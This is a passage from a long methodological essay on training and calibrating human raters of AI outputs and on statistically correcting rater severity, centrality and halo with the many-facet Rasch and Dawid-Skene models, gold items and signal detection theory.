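Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, combined the results of over four times as many studies as a 1994 review. They found that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy, but that the improvement depends on how researchers measure accuracy. One of the measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores for different people and the target scores. A rater who scores everyone a point too low can still get a perfect result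 on this measure, so the improvement doesn't show that training makes severe raters less severe.

*Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) pooled four earlier experiments, with 471 students at three US universities, to examine where the differences between scores came from. The experimenters had randomly assigned 302 students to 45 minutes of frame-of-reference training. The other 169 heard the same definitions and watched a general video about assessing performance.

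All the students then scored two videos of an executive playing a sales manager in a meeting with a subordinate. They rated five qualities, including leadership and decisiveness. Experienced raters had judged one manager's performance below average and the other's above average.

| Source of the variation in scores | Trained | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the performance was strong or weak | 54.6% | 33.5% |
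| Raters differing over how far apart the two performances were | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Remaining variation, including random error | 25.9% | 39.3% |

The trained students' scores depended more on the performance and less on who was scoring. Training helped mostly with the weaker video. Both groups scored the stronger manager about the same, but the control group scored the weaker one higher on five of the six ratings (one for each of the five qualities and one overall).

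The experiment used only one video at each level, so the trained students may have reacted to something else that differed between the managers, such as age. It also can't show whether training helps people choose between two good performances. A developer comparing two strong AI models will often have to choose between two competent answers, and training that mainly helps raters recognise poor work might do little to help with that.

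### Practice and explanation

Gorman and colleagues' control group had no practice video, so practice alone could explain some of the difference. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) separated the parts of the method and used a stricter control group. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. The training content increased agreement among raters but didn't make them more accurate than the control group.

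This is how a group can end up like the South raters, who agreed perfectly on the wrong scores. If agreement rises after a trainer spends an hour explaining the rubric, the raters may only have learned to make the same mistakes. These results suggest cutting the lecture, rather than the practice and feedback, when time is short.

Group discussion may also matter less than it seems. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, Raczynski (2014) randomly assigned 66 raters of school essays to train in a group or at their own pace with individual help from a trainer. The two methods were equally effective on 50 test essays. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much either method helped, but it suggests that people who rate AI outputs from home could train individually.

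### Consistent raters who are still harsh

Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, studied eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters of essays from an English placement exam at the University of California, Los Angeles. Before training, the inexperienced raters tended to be harsher and less consistent. Training narrowed the gap between the two groups and made most raters more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained.

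An invented example shows how a rater can become consistent without becoming less severe:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Rater before training | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Rater after training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |

After training, a rater may rank texts in the right order and space their scores correctly but still be a point too harsh on average. This is useful progress because a developer can statistically correct a constant difference, but not random variation.

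Other studies of language tests have found similar results. In *Effects of Rater Training on the Assessment of L2 English Oral Proficiency*, raters became more consistent after training, but their differences in severity grew. Eckes, who studies language testing, cites research in which severity differences persisted within groups of raters for three years. According to *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003), strong rater effects can persist even under strict quality control.

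These differences aren't always large. Among the trained students in Gorman and colleagues' study, a general tendency to score high or low accounted for only 1.7% of the variation, about as little as among the HealthBench physicians.

In a test of AI voice agents, raters differed widely in how harshly they scored, even after calibration. Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, had three people rate 209 recordings from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The raters had descriptions for scores of 1, 3 and 5, and held a calibration meeting before the main batch. On speech clarity, one rater averaged 3.74 and another 4.85. On audio clarity, the lowest and highest averages were 3.66 and 4.78. All three heard the same recordings, so differences between the recordings can't explain the gaps.

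Krippendorff's alpha for the three raters was between −0.15 and 0.08 on every quality. Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low values to scores bunched near the top of the scale, not to real disagreement. That can't be the whole explanation for speech and audio clarity, because one rater's average was more than a point higher than another's on the same recordings, which means they were applying different standards. The meeting may still have helped, since nobody measured the raters' agreement before it.

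### Training people to recognise AI text

Asking raters whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a convenient way to test rater training, because the question has a right answer. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, using GPT-3, now a very old model. Crowdworkers each read five passages and rated them from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Without training, they were right 49.9% of the time, which is about chance.

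Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new people. In *Instructions*, people read about which features could help them identify machine text, such as repetition, and which could mislead them, such as grammar. In *Examples*, they judged three practice passages and saw the right answer and an explanation after each. In *Comparison*, they saw three pairs of passages, each with one by a human and one by a machine, and chose which was the machine's.

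| Training | Accuracy overall | Stories | News | Recipes | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 50% | 56% | 50% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 57% | 53% | 56% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 56% | 52% | 51% | 53% |

Only the overall gain from examples was statistically significant, and no method clearly improved accuracy on any one kind of text. The examples combined practice with feedback, the two parts of training that McCusker and Hauenstein found useful, but raters practiced on only three passages.

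Training with examples also raised the share of "definitely" answers by about 14 percentage points, while accuracy rose by about five. The crowdworkers were already overconfident, and this training probably made them more so. A developer who asked them whether the training helped might have got a misleadingly positive answer.

Agreement between raters was also a poor guide to their accuracy. Alpha peaked at only 0.11, for stories after the written instructions, when raters were right only half the time.

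The examples changed what people paid attention to. In samples of 150 comments, the share about a passage's form, such as spelling or tone, fell from 47% without training to 33% with examples, while the share about its content rose from 25% to 50%. Looking at content makes more sense when a model writes fluently, but these readers still couldn't reliably use it to tell which passages a machine had written.

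People with long experience of AI writing are far better at recognizing it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired such people to judge whether a human or an AI wrote each of 300 articles. The AI articles came from newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The raters had received no special training or feedback, but the majority vote of five raters was wrong on only one article.

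Voting explains only a little of this success. If five people are each right 55% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right only 59% of the time. For the majority to be wrong about once in 300 articles, each person would need to be right about 93% of the time.

The two studies used different texts and models, so comparing them doesn't precisely measure how much experience helps. Russell and colleagues also chose people who already used AI often, and some of them may have been sensitive to prose style before they started using it. Still, for recognising AI prose, recruiting experienced people seems likely to work better than giving crowdworkers three examples. Being able to recognise AI prose doesn't necessarily make someone a better judge of whether an explanation is good.

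### Before and after calibration rounds

Many projects now use *calibration rounds*, in which raters score a small batch, discuss their disagreements and then score again. The second batch should contain new items, because otherwise raters can repeat the answers they agreed on without having learned to judge other items.

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether chatbots giving mental-health support leave users to think for themselves. Seven psychology graduate students scored replies for features such as how directive they were. Badawi and colleagues compared their scores with those agreed on by the three experts who wrote the rubric.

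*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a tool that traces an AI model's mistake to the parts of the input that contributed to it. Two people sorted the results both by how well the tool explained each mistake and by the kind of failure it revealed. There were no target scores, so the study measured only how often the two people agreed.

| Ratings | Before discussion | After discussion |
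|---|---|---|
| Badawi: match with experts, all seven reviewers | 73.6% | 77.4% |
| Badawi: match with experts, six reviewers kept | 74.2% | 78.8% |
| Tan: how well the tool explained the mistake | 47.4% of 19 cases | 88.2% of 34 cases |
| Tan: kind of failure | 58.3% of 12 cases | 83.3% of 24 cases |

Badawi and colleagues report in their appendix that the two rounds used different items, so memory of the first round's items can't explain the gain. But each reviewer gave up to 400 scores per round, and one user message with its five replies required 80, so each round covered only about five user messages. The second five may have been easier. A second group that scored both batches without the discussion would have helped to rule this out.

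Six of the seven reviewers improved by between 0.8 and 7.8 percentage points after training. The seventh got slightly worse, and the project dropped that person from the final panel. Dropping them was reasonable quality control, but it raises the reported average gain from 3.8 points to 4.6. Readers need the 3.8-point figure to judge how well the training worked, because it includes everyone who took it.

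Tan and colleagues' improvement was much larger. Their second batch was probably also new, because the 19 cases before the discussion and the 34 after it add up to the study's total of usable coding mistakes. For the first question, the 95% confidence intervals were 27% to 68% before and 73% to 95% after, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For the second question, the intervals overlapped.

The discussion aligned the definitions of the categories, which may explain why it helped so much. Two people who use the same label for different things can fix that in one meeting, but a meeting won't help as much if they understand the categories and see different things in the data. It is also unclear whether the improvement extends to the mathematics and instruction-following mistakes from the first round, because Tan and colleagues measured agreement again only on coding mistakes.

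Calibration can take less time and money than the ratings themselves. Badawi and colleagues spent 15 hours and $1,500 introducing reviewers to the task and running workshops, and another 40 hours and $2,500 writing the manual and calibrating the experts. The main round of rating took 163 hours and cost $6,528.

### What five items can establish

Raters can show high agreement by chance when the calibration set is small. In Ding (2026), *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, two experts judged how well people and AI systems interpreted simultaneously from English into Chinese. The experts first scored five human performances separately to check that they shared a standard.

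| Quality | Intraclass correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of meaning | 0.97 | 0.74 to 0.997 |
| Quality of the Chinese | 0.93 | 0.27 to 0.99 |

The correlation for the quality of the Chinese was 0.93, but the data are also compatible with 0.27, so Ding describes the agreement as anywhere from poor to excellent.

The interval is so wide because a single score can change the result. If two raters both score five explanations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, their intraclass correlation is 1. If one of them gives the last explanation a 2 instead of a 5, the correlation drops to 0.53. With 50 explanations, ten at each score, the same disagreement would lower it only to 0.96.

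After the calibration, Ding's two raters scored everything together and settled their disagreements by discussion. This may well have caught mistakes that one person would have missed, but it left only one score for each performance. The small calibration set is therefore the only evidence of how well the two experts agreed when they worked separately.

### Whose standard the raters learn

Training can be a way of manufacturing consensus. Suppose two companies train raters to give an overall score to explanations A and B, and each company takes its target scores from a different person:

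| Source of the target scores | A | B | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 5 | 2 | Perfect |
| Ruth | 3 | 4 | Perfect |

Each company could report that its raters agree completely, and the two would still pick different winners. The agreement shows that the raters learned what the trainer taught, but not whether other readers share the trainer's taste. The same concern applies to SummEval's experts, who saw each other's scores.

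A project can also create consensus by dropping raters whose ratings don't match the target. This removes inaccurate raters when the target is a matter of fact, but on matters of taste it removes a point of view and makes the remaining panel look more reliable.

The usual reply is that some tasks, such as content moderation, need a single standard. Raczynski's essays came from a statewide writing test, and a pupil's mark shouldn't depend on who reads the essay. This justifies having one standard, but a developer still has to explain why it should be Jonas's and not Ruth's.

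The objection is strongest when raters are meant to represent other people. If a developer wants to know which explanations the public prefers, training raters to value brevity makes their ratings a poor measure of that preference. In Coyne's terms, training suits raters who *extend* the designers' judgment, but it can damage the *evidence* that raters provide about a community.

Many tasks fall between these cases, and for those a developer can train raters on only some parts of quality. The trainer could give everyone practice at finding false statements, then ask for an overall score without setting a target for it. Ines would be more likely to notice the sentence about air and lower her 5 to a 3, while Jonas and Ruth would keep their 2 and 4. The training would reduce error without removing genuine disagreement from the data.

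Trainers need to choose examples carefully, because raters can learn unintended lessons from them. If every explanation that earns a 5 for accuracy is also short, raters may learn that short explanations are good. The trainer can avoid this by including accurate explanations that are long, plain or full of comparisons.

It also helps to keep the experts' original scores. Raczynski's experts scored each essay independently before agreeing on a target, and he kept both sets of scores to see where they had differed. With this record, a trainer can correct raters firmly when all the experts gave an explanation a 3, and more cautiously when their scores ranged from 2 to 5. Raters can also score a batch before training begins, so that the developer knows how much they disagreed at the start.

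### Drift

Raters' standards can also change after training, which researchers call *drift*. Someone who has read hundreds of fluent explanations, each with one small mistake, may start giving them a 4 even though they should get a 3 under the rubric. Sayyad and colleagues mention drift over several weeks as a disadvantage of human raters compared with AI judges, but they didn't measure how much their own raters drifted.

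Agreement statistics can miss drift, because raters who all become lenient at the same rate will agree as well in the fourth week as in the first. This is a particular problem when a developer has people rate an old model in the first week and a new one in the fourth. If the raters have become 0.3 points more lenient by then, the new model will seem 0.3 points better than it is. Mixing the two models' answers throughout the project largely avoids this, because any change in standards then affects both models about equally.

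Mixing the answers protects the comparison but doesn't bring the raters back to the original standard. They need more feedback for that. In *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, Attali (2020) points out that working raters rarely get immediate feedback because it takes too much effort to prepare. He proposes automating part of that work so that raters can receive feedback while scoring as well as in training beforehand.

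## Estimating and correcting individual rater habits

Training often leaves raters consistent but not equally strict, so the language-testing researcher McNamara advised accepting the remaining differences and compensating for them. Eckes quotes this advice in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), which explains how a statistical model can estimate raters' habits and adjust the scores.

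### Severity, centrality and halo

Besides severity, raters can show *centrality*, where they avoid both ends of the scale, and *halo*, where one impression influences their scores on every dimension. Ines liked the marbles in explanation B. If that led her to score its accuracy highly too, her accuracy score shows a halo.

These habits distort comparisons between models in different ways. In the following invented cases, raters score models X and Y from 1 to 5:

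| Habit | Situation | X deserves | Y deserves | X gets | Y gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A rater who takes off a point scores 80% of X's answers and 20% of Y's | 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Centrality | A rater who halves every distance from 3 scores both models | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Halo | A rater who loves Y's vivid style scores both models for accuracy | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Severity matters here because the severe rater scored a larger share of one model's answers than of the other's. If that rater had scored half of each model's answers, both models would average 3.5. Centrality shrinks the gap between the models' scores, so a developer needs more ratings to detect it. Halo can give the less accurate model a higher accuracy score even when the same people rate both.

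In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested ways of assigning translations to raters, using nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations by professional translators. They simulated many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often a repeat study confirmed the first one's ranking of the systems. They strongly recommend giving all the systems' translations of a text to the same rater, so that a rater's leniency can't give one system an advantage. They only weakly recommend subtracting each rater's average from their scores afterwards and dividing by the spread of those scores, because this helped most in studies that didn't follow their other advice.

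Halo is harder to demonstrate than severity. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), people's ratings of AI-written feedback tended to rise and fall together across several dimensions, while an AI reviewer's ratings were almost unrelated for most pairs of dimensions. Halo would produce the human pattern, but so would feedback that is good in several ways. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) found similar overlap in ratings of tutors, and left open whether it came from how the dimensions were defined or how raters perceived them.

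Better evidence comes from changing one property of an answer and checking whether raters' scores for another property also change. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used this method to show that an assertive tone strongly biases people's judgments of whether an answer is factual.

Raters could try to limit halo by scoring one dimension at a time. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested this with AI models that grade essays and found that asking for each dimension's score separately halved the halo. Human raters could score every answer for accuracy before scoring any for vividness, but they may remember their first impressions, so the benefit could be smaller.

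### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates severity from the ratings themselves. It extends a model by the statistician Georg Rasch, which explains test answers by a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, describe the extension, which adds the severity of the judge. For AI outputs, the equation is

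ln(Pₙᵢⱼₖ ÷ Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τₖ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pₙᵢⱼₖ | The probability that rater j gives output n a score of k on dimension i |
| θₙ | The quality of output n |
| δᵢ | How hard it is to score highly on dimension i |
| ρⱼ | The severity of rater j |
| τₖ | How hard it is to get a k instead of the next lower score |

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of a score of k against the score just below it. Its unit is the *logit*. Higher quality raises these odds, and the other three terms lower them.

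With only two categories, fail and pass, there is a single step. If δ and τ are both 0, the equation becomes

P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − ρ))

A rater with severity ρ = −0.5 passes an output of quality θ = 1 with probability 0.82, because θ − ρ is 1.5. For a rater with severity ρ = 1, θ − ρ is 0 and the probability falls to 0.50.

| Quality of the output | Lenient rater (−0.5) | Severe rater (+1) |
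|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The two raters are 1.5 logits apart in both rows, but the choice of rater matters far more for the first output. Nearly all raters pass an excellent answer, so a rater's severity mostly affects borderline ones.

A computer program searches for the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that make the observed ratings most likely. It can then convert each output's quality into a *fair average*, the score we would expect a rater of average severity to give that output.

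The Council of Europe chapter also gives each rater a fair average, the average score they would have given if all the raters had scored equally good work. Its data come from 18 trained raters who scored German essays from 2 to 5. Rater 14 and Rater 10 had almost the same raw averages, 3.45 and 3.48, but their fair averages were 3.15 and 3.94. Rater 10 was much more lenient but had scored weaker essays. Subtracting each rater's raw average would have treated the two as about equally strict.

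In Linacre and colleagues' data, 15 judges scored 287 candidates for a laboratory qualification, with three judges per candidate. One candidate scored 25 out of 45 and another scored 33, but after adjustment their estimated abilities were almost identical, at 0.43 and 0.41 logits. With a pass mark of 30, the choice of judges would have decided which of them passed. The adjustment hardly changed most candidates' positions, though, and the rank correlation between raw scores and adjusted measures was 0.976.

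AI judges can differ in severity too. Sunkavalli had 12 of them score 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and their severities spanned 219 points. Severity doesn't affect how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores, and those correlations all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Adjusting a judge's scores after comparing them with human scores on 30 to 100 essays was enough to remove most of the error that such an adjustment could remove.

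The model can represent centrality if each rater has their own thresholds, written τⱼₖ. Suppose the scale has three scores and an output's quality is 1 logit above the rater's severity. A rater with thresholds of −0.5 and +0.5 gives the middle score 35% of the time. A rater with thresholds of −3 and +3 gives it 87% of the time, because an output must be very bad or very good before another score becomes more likely.

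The standard model has no term for halo. It also treats each rater's severity as constant and all raters as equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes newer versions that drop some of these assumptions, for example by letting severity change during a project. Estimating the extra terms requires more data.

### Why raters need outputs in common

Suppose Jonas scores only model X's answers and Ruth scores only model Y's, and X's average score is one point lower than Y's. X may be worse, or Jonas may be harsher. The equation contains only the difference θ − ρ, so lowering the quality of all X's answers by one logit changes the predicted ratings exactly as much as raising Jonas's severity by one logit. We therefore can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right, even with ten thousand more answers from each model, if they are split between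 the raters the same way.

Having raters score some of the same answers solves the problem. If Jonas also scores some of Y's answers and gives them a point less than Ruth does, his severity explains the gap, and X may be as good as Y. If Jonas shares answers with Ines, and Ines shares others with Ruth, the program can still put all three on one scale, even if Jonas and Ruth have none in common.

Comparing raters requires answers in common that link them all, directly or through other raters, and having several ratings of every answer doesn't guarantee this. Two raters scored each German essay, but the raters would still have formed three groups with no essays in common. The organisers therefore had one further rater score two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles, which connected everyone. The same problem can arise when each rater scores only one dimension. If Jonas scores accuracy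 for every answer and Ruth scores vividness, accuracy scores could be low because accuracy is hard to achieve or because Jonas is strict. Linacre and colleagues recommend rotating the judges.

Random assignment is a weaker substitute. If a project randomly assigns many answers to raters, each rater should get about the same average quality, so a low average score suggests a severe rater. This works for comparing raters but not for judging whether a particular answer got a harsh rater.

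### OpenAI's summary ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI collected for an early study of training with human feedback. The dataset contains 6,312 ratings by 15 trained raters, who scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including human writers and a method that copies an article's first three sentences.

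Agreement was modest, with quadratic weighted kappa ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to skewed scores, since most raters gave many 7s. But the raters also differed in severity, with three fairly lenient and three fairly severe. Rater 10 was both severe and unusually likely to give scores near the middle of the scale.

T5, a model trained on example summaries, had the highest raw average score among the AI systems. A model trained on summaries of news articles came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. After adjusting for the raters, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other AI systems and the human writers. Rater 10 had scored one of these two models, which helps explain why it rose.

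However, some of the change may be unrelated to raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a simpler statistical model with no rater terms, after rounding the average of several raters' scores to a whole number. This alone moved the AI model trained with human feedback from third place to second.

The larger problem is that they fitted a separate model to each system's ratings. To estimate severity at all, a program needs a fixed zero, and the usual choice is to set the average severity of the raters to zero. If every system has its own fit, zero may mean something different each time. Here is what can happen to two equally good systems:

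| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 1 |
| Its raters' true severities | 0 and +1 | −1 and 0 |
| Severities after setting their average to zero | −0.5 and +0.5 | −0.5 and +0.5 |
| Estimated quality | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The adjustment removed the differences between raters within each system but kept the difference between the two panels. System X still looks worse because its raters were harsher, which is the distortion the model was supposed to correct.

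Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish don't describe a shared zero for the 19 fits, or any raters whose severity they held fixed across them. If the same raters had scored every system equally often, zero would mean the same thing in each fit and the problem would largely disappear. But severity would then also have affected all the raw averages about equally, so correcting for it should have changed the ranking very little. Most raters did score all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so it is unclear how much of the new ranking comes from correcting for severity and how much from the zero point shifting between fits.

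They tried adding a term for the system to a single model, but the program couldn't estimate it, probably because each summary comes from only one system, so the model can't separate a system's quality from the qualities of its summaries. A simpler option would be to fit one model to all the summaries without that term, then average the estimated summary qualities for each system. Because of the overlap between raters, the estimates for all the summaries would share the same zero point.

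Fitting separate models to two groups of raters does less harm when a study doesn't compare levels between the groups. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one model to people's ratings of 1,600 summaries and another to AI judges' ratings. They compared the two sets of quality estimates using correlations, which don't change if one scale shifts. The rank correlation was 0.37, or 0.69 with only the three expert raters and the larger AI models. Their main analysis looked at which summaries were hard to judge. They repeated it using other ways of aligning the scales and reached the same conclusions.

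A changed ranking also needs to be tested, because the change could be due to chance. Sunkavalli ranked AI judges by their agreement with people before and after adjusting for severity. The largest reversal was 0.029, far below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report no comparable test of their ranking.

They call their analysis a proof of concept and recommend repeating it with more ratings and more dimensions. Many of their estimates of a rater's habits for a single system are based on small samples. They also say that four dimensions are too few to firmly check the model's assumptions, one of which is that all the dimensions reflect a single underlying quality. The four scores were closely correlated, with an average internal consistency of 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. But a halo effect would produce the same result, because a rater who liked a summary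 would score it highly on every dimension.

### Weighing raters by their errors

The Rasch model suits ordered scores. For categories such as "pass" and "fail", or "joke", "insult" and "threat", researchers often use a model that Dawid and Skene (1979) developed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often doctors recorded patients' details wrongly when nobody knew the right answers.

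The Dawid-Skene model gives each item one true category and each rater a table of error rates. Ines's table might show that she passes 95% of good explanations and also 40% of bad ones. The model therefore distinguishes a rater who passes too much from one who fails too much, even if both make the same number of mistakes. The probability that an item belongs to a category is proportional to

share of all items in that category × probability of each rater's label if the item belongs there

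Suppose half of all explanations are good. Two raters who are right 60% of the time say "pass", and one who is right 90% of the time says "fail":

| True category | Share of items | Says "pass" | Says "pass" | Says "fail" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Fail | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.072 |

The chance that "pass" is correct is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.072), or 20%, even though two of the three labels were "pass". If 80% of all explanations were good, the same labels would give a 50% chance.

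In practice, nobody knows the error rates at the start. The program finds them by alternating between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out as formulas:

1. Using the current error rates, calculate the probability of each category for every item. A majority vote can supply the first set of probabilities.
2. Using those probabilities, recalculate each rater's error rates and the share of items in each category.

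The program repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing. As an example of the second step, suppose three explanations currently have a 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 chance of being good, and Ines passes the first and third. Her estimated rate of passing good explanations is (0.9 + 0.3) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3), or 60%.

A program can estimate which raters are accurate without an answer key by comparing how often they agree with each other. If raters make their mistakes independently, two raters with 60% accuracy will agree on 52% of items, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Either of them will agree on 58% of items with a rater who is 90% accurate. That small difference identifies the better rater, but with only 50 items, chance could easily hide it.

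The agreement rates would be the same if the three raters had accuracies of 40%, 40% and 10%, so the program has to be built on the assumption that raters are mostly better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, note that the model can't distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones if too many raters give wrong answers on purpose. A single rater who is always wrong does no harm, because the program learns to reverse that rater's labels. It also learns to ignore a rater who passes 90% of outputs regardless of quality.

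Passonneau and Carpenter used the model to infer a word's meaning in each sentence from the labels of up to 25 crowdworkers. These labels cost less than half as much as the usual approach with trained annotators. For most sentences the model gave one meaning a high probability, even for words on which the trained annotators had agreed poorly. The accuracy of those probabilities depends on raters making independent mistakes, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) lists among the model's assumptions.

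That assumption fails for the South raters. All three missed the sentence about air, so the program would rate them as highly accurate and label B correct. If a fourth rater noticed the sentence, the program would lower its estimate of that rater's accuracy. An extension called GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is and allows for more mistakes on hard items. It still couldn't detect that B was wrong if nearly everyone missed the same sentence.

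### A minority view counted as a mistake

The Rasch and Dawid-Skene models both assume one true value per item, which causes trouble when careful raters disagree about what counts as good.

Suppose seven readers share Ruth's taste and three share Jonas's. They compare 100 pairs of explanations, each pair containing a plain one and a vivid one in random order. Ruth's group always chooses the vivid one and Jonas's group always chooses the plain one. Fitting the Dawid-Skene model would give near certainty that the vivid explanation is better in every pair, and an error rate of 100% for Jonas's group. A vote by Jonas for the plain explanation would then count as evidence for the vivid one.

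In the Rasch model, whether a rater counts as severe or erratic can depend on which explanations are in the batch. If every explanation is vivid, Jonas gives each one a 2 where Ruth gives a 4, so the model rates him as severe and adjusts his scores up towards hers. If the batch contains equal numbers of plain explanations like A and vivid ones like B, neither rater counts as severe. With seven readers like Ruth and three like Jonas, the expected scores are about 3.6 for A and 3.4 for B. Ruth's scores differ from these by 0.6 and Jonas's by 1.4, so he appears erratic even though he applies his standard consistently.

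*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) defends the Rasch approach on the grounds that it doesn't require raters to agree. Raters with different severities should give different scores, as long as each one interprets the questions consistently. That is an advantage over a majority vote. Severity is a single number, though, so it can show that a rater applies a higher standard to everything, but not that the rater values different things.

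Raters of this second kind are found even among trained experts. The Council of Europe chapter cites research in which experienced language examiners fell into types, with some concentrating on vocabulary and syntax and others giving more weight to correctness or fluency. Researchers can fit models that allow each rater their own true value, but these models require richer data than one score from each rater for each output.

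*Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that the Rasch tradition requires the data to fit the model, whereas other statisticians would look for a model that fits the data. A project that follows this rule strictly might drop poorly fitting raters such as Jonas. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% of raters on each habit for feedback or retraining. Before retraining Jonas, someone should read a few of the explanations he marked down and ask him why he did so.

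## Testing raters against known answers and independent evidence

Agreement among raters can't reveal a mistake they all share, such as the South raters' oversight. The developer could have exposed it by including a single explanation it already knew to be false.

### Gold items and planted flaws

A *gold item* is an item whose correct rating the developer knows in advance. The developer mixes gold items into ordinary work without telling raters which ones they are. A developer can make one by planting a flaw in a sound text, such as changing "Water expands as it freezes" in explanation A to "Water shrinks as it freezes". Some raters should see the original version too, because a rater who marks everything as false would catch every planted flaw.

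Many projects test raters before hiring them. *UniSumEval* (2024), which presents a set of rated summaries, describes a test of ten comprehension questions that resembled the real task. Only people with full marks could join. This rule is strict, because someone who gets 90% of such questions right has only a 35% chance of answering all ten correctly (0.9¹⁰).

Tests like this are still more informative than a good record on a crowdsourcing site. *LongEval* (2023) planted errors in summaries and asked people to find them. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with the site's "Master" qualification and approval ratings above 90% were right 62% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time.

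Claims of expertise also need testing. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people whether "they" referred to one person or several in sentences with known answers. Crowdworkers who said they were experts in the English language scored 68.5%, other crowdworkers 69.0%, and local students who had studied the subject 80.8%. The paper suggests that the crowdsourcing site's phrase "English language" didn't make clear that it meant linguistics.

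Very easy gold items only show that raters are paying attention. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* paired some answers with a "distractor", an answer to a completely different request, and raters scored the distractor lower over 97% of the time. But the same pool of crowdworkers overlooked most factual errors in a later experiment. They also rated the distractors as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request, which looks like a halo effect.

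Gold items should cover only matters with an accepted answer, such as whether the statements are true. If the developer used Jonas's 5 and 2 as the right scores for A and B, Ruth would fail the test.

Readers often can't tell whether a project tested its raters. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites a review that found only 7 of 71 papers with human ratings of summaries described their quality control.

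### Skill and strictness

Suppose Jonas and Ruth check explanations for false statements, and the developer has planted flaws in some of them. Jonas flags 80% of the flawed explanations and 20% of the sound ones. Ruth flags 50% of the flawed explanations and 5% of the sound ones. Jonas finds more flaws but also raises more false alarms.

*Signal detection theory* separates a rater's skill from how readily the rater flags things. It assumes that each explanation gives the rater some impression of wrongness. These impressions vary, but flawed explanations give a stronger one on average. The rater flags an explanation when the impression passes a personal threshold. Skill, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from flawed and sound explanations:

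d′ = z(share of flawed items flagged) − z(share of sound items flagged)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0.84 for 80%, −0.84 for 20%, 0 for 50% and −1.64 for 5%. Jonas's d′ is therefore 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and Ruth's is 0 + 1.64 = 1.64. If the average sound explanation is at 0, Jonas starts flagging at 0.84 and Ruth at 1.64.

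| | d′ | Threshold | Accuracy if half are flawed | Accuracy if one in ten is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 1.68 | 0.84 | 80% | 80% |
| Ruth | 1.64 | 1.64 | 72.5% | 90.5% |

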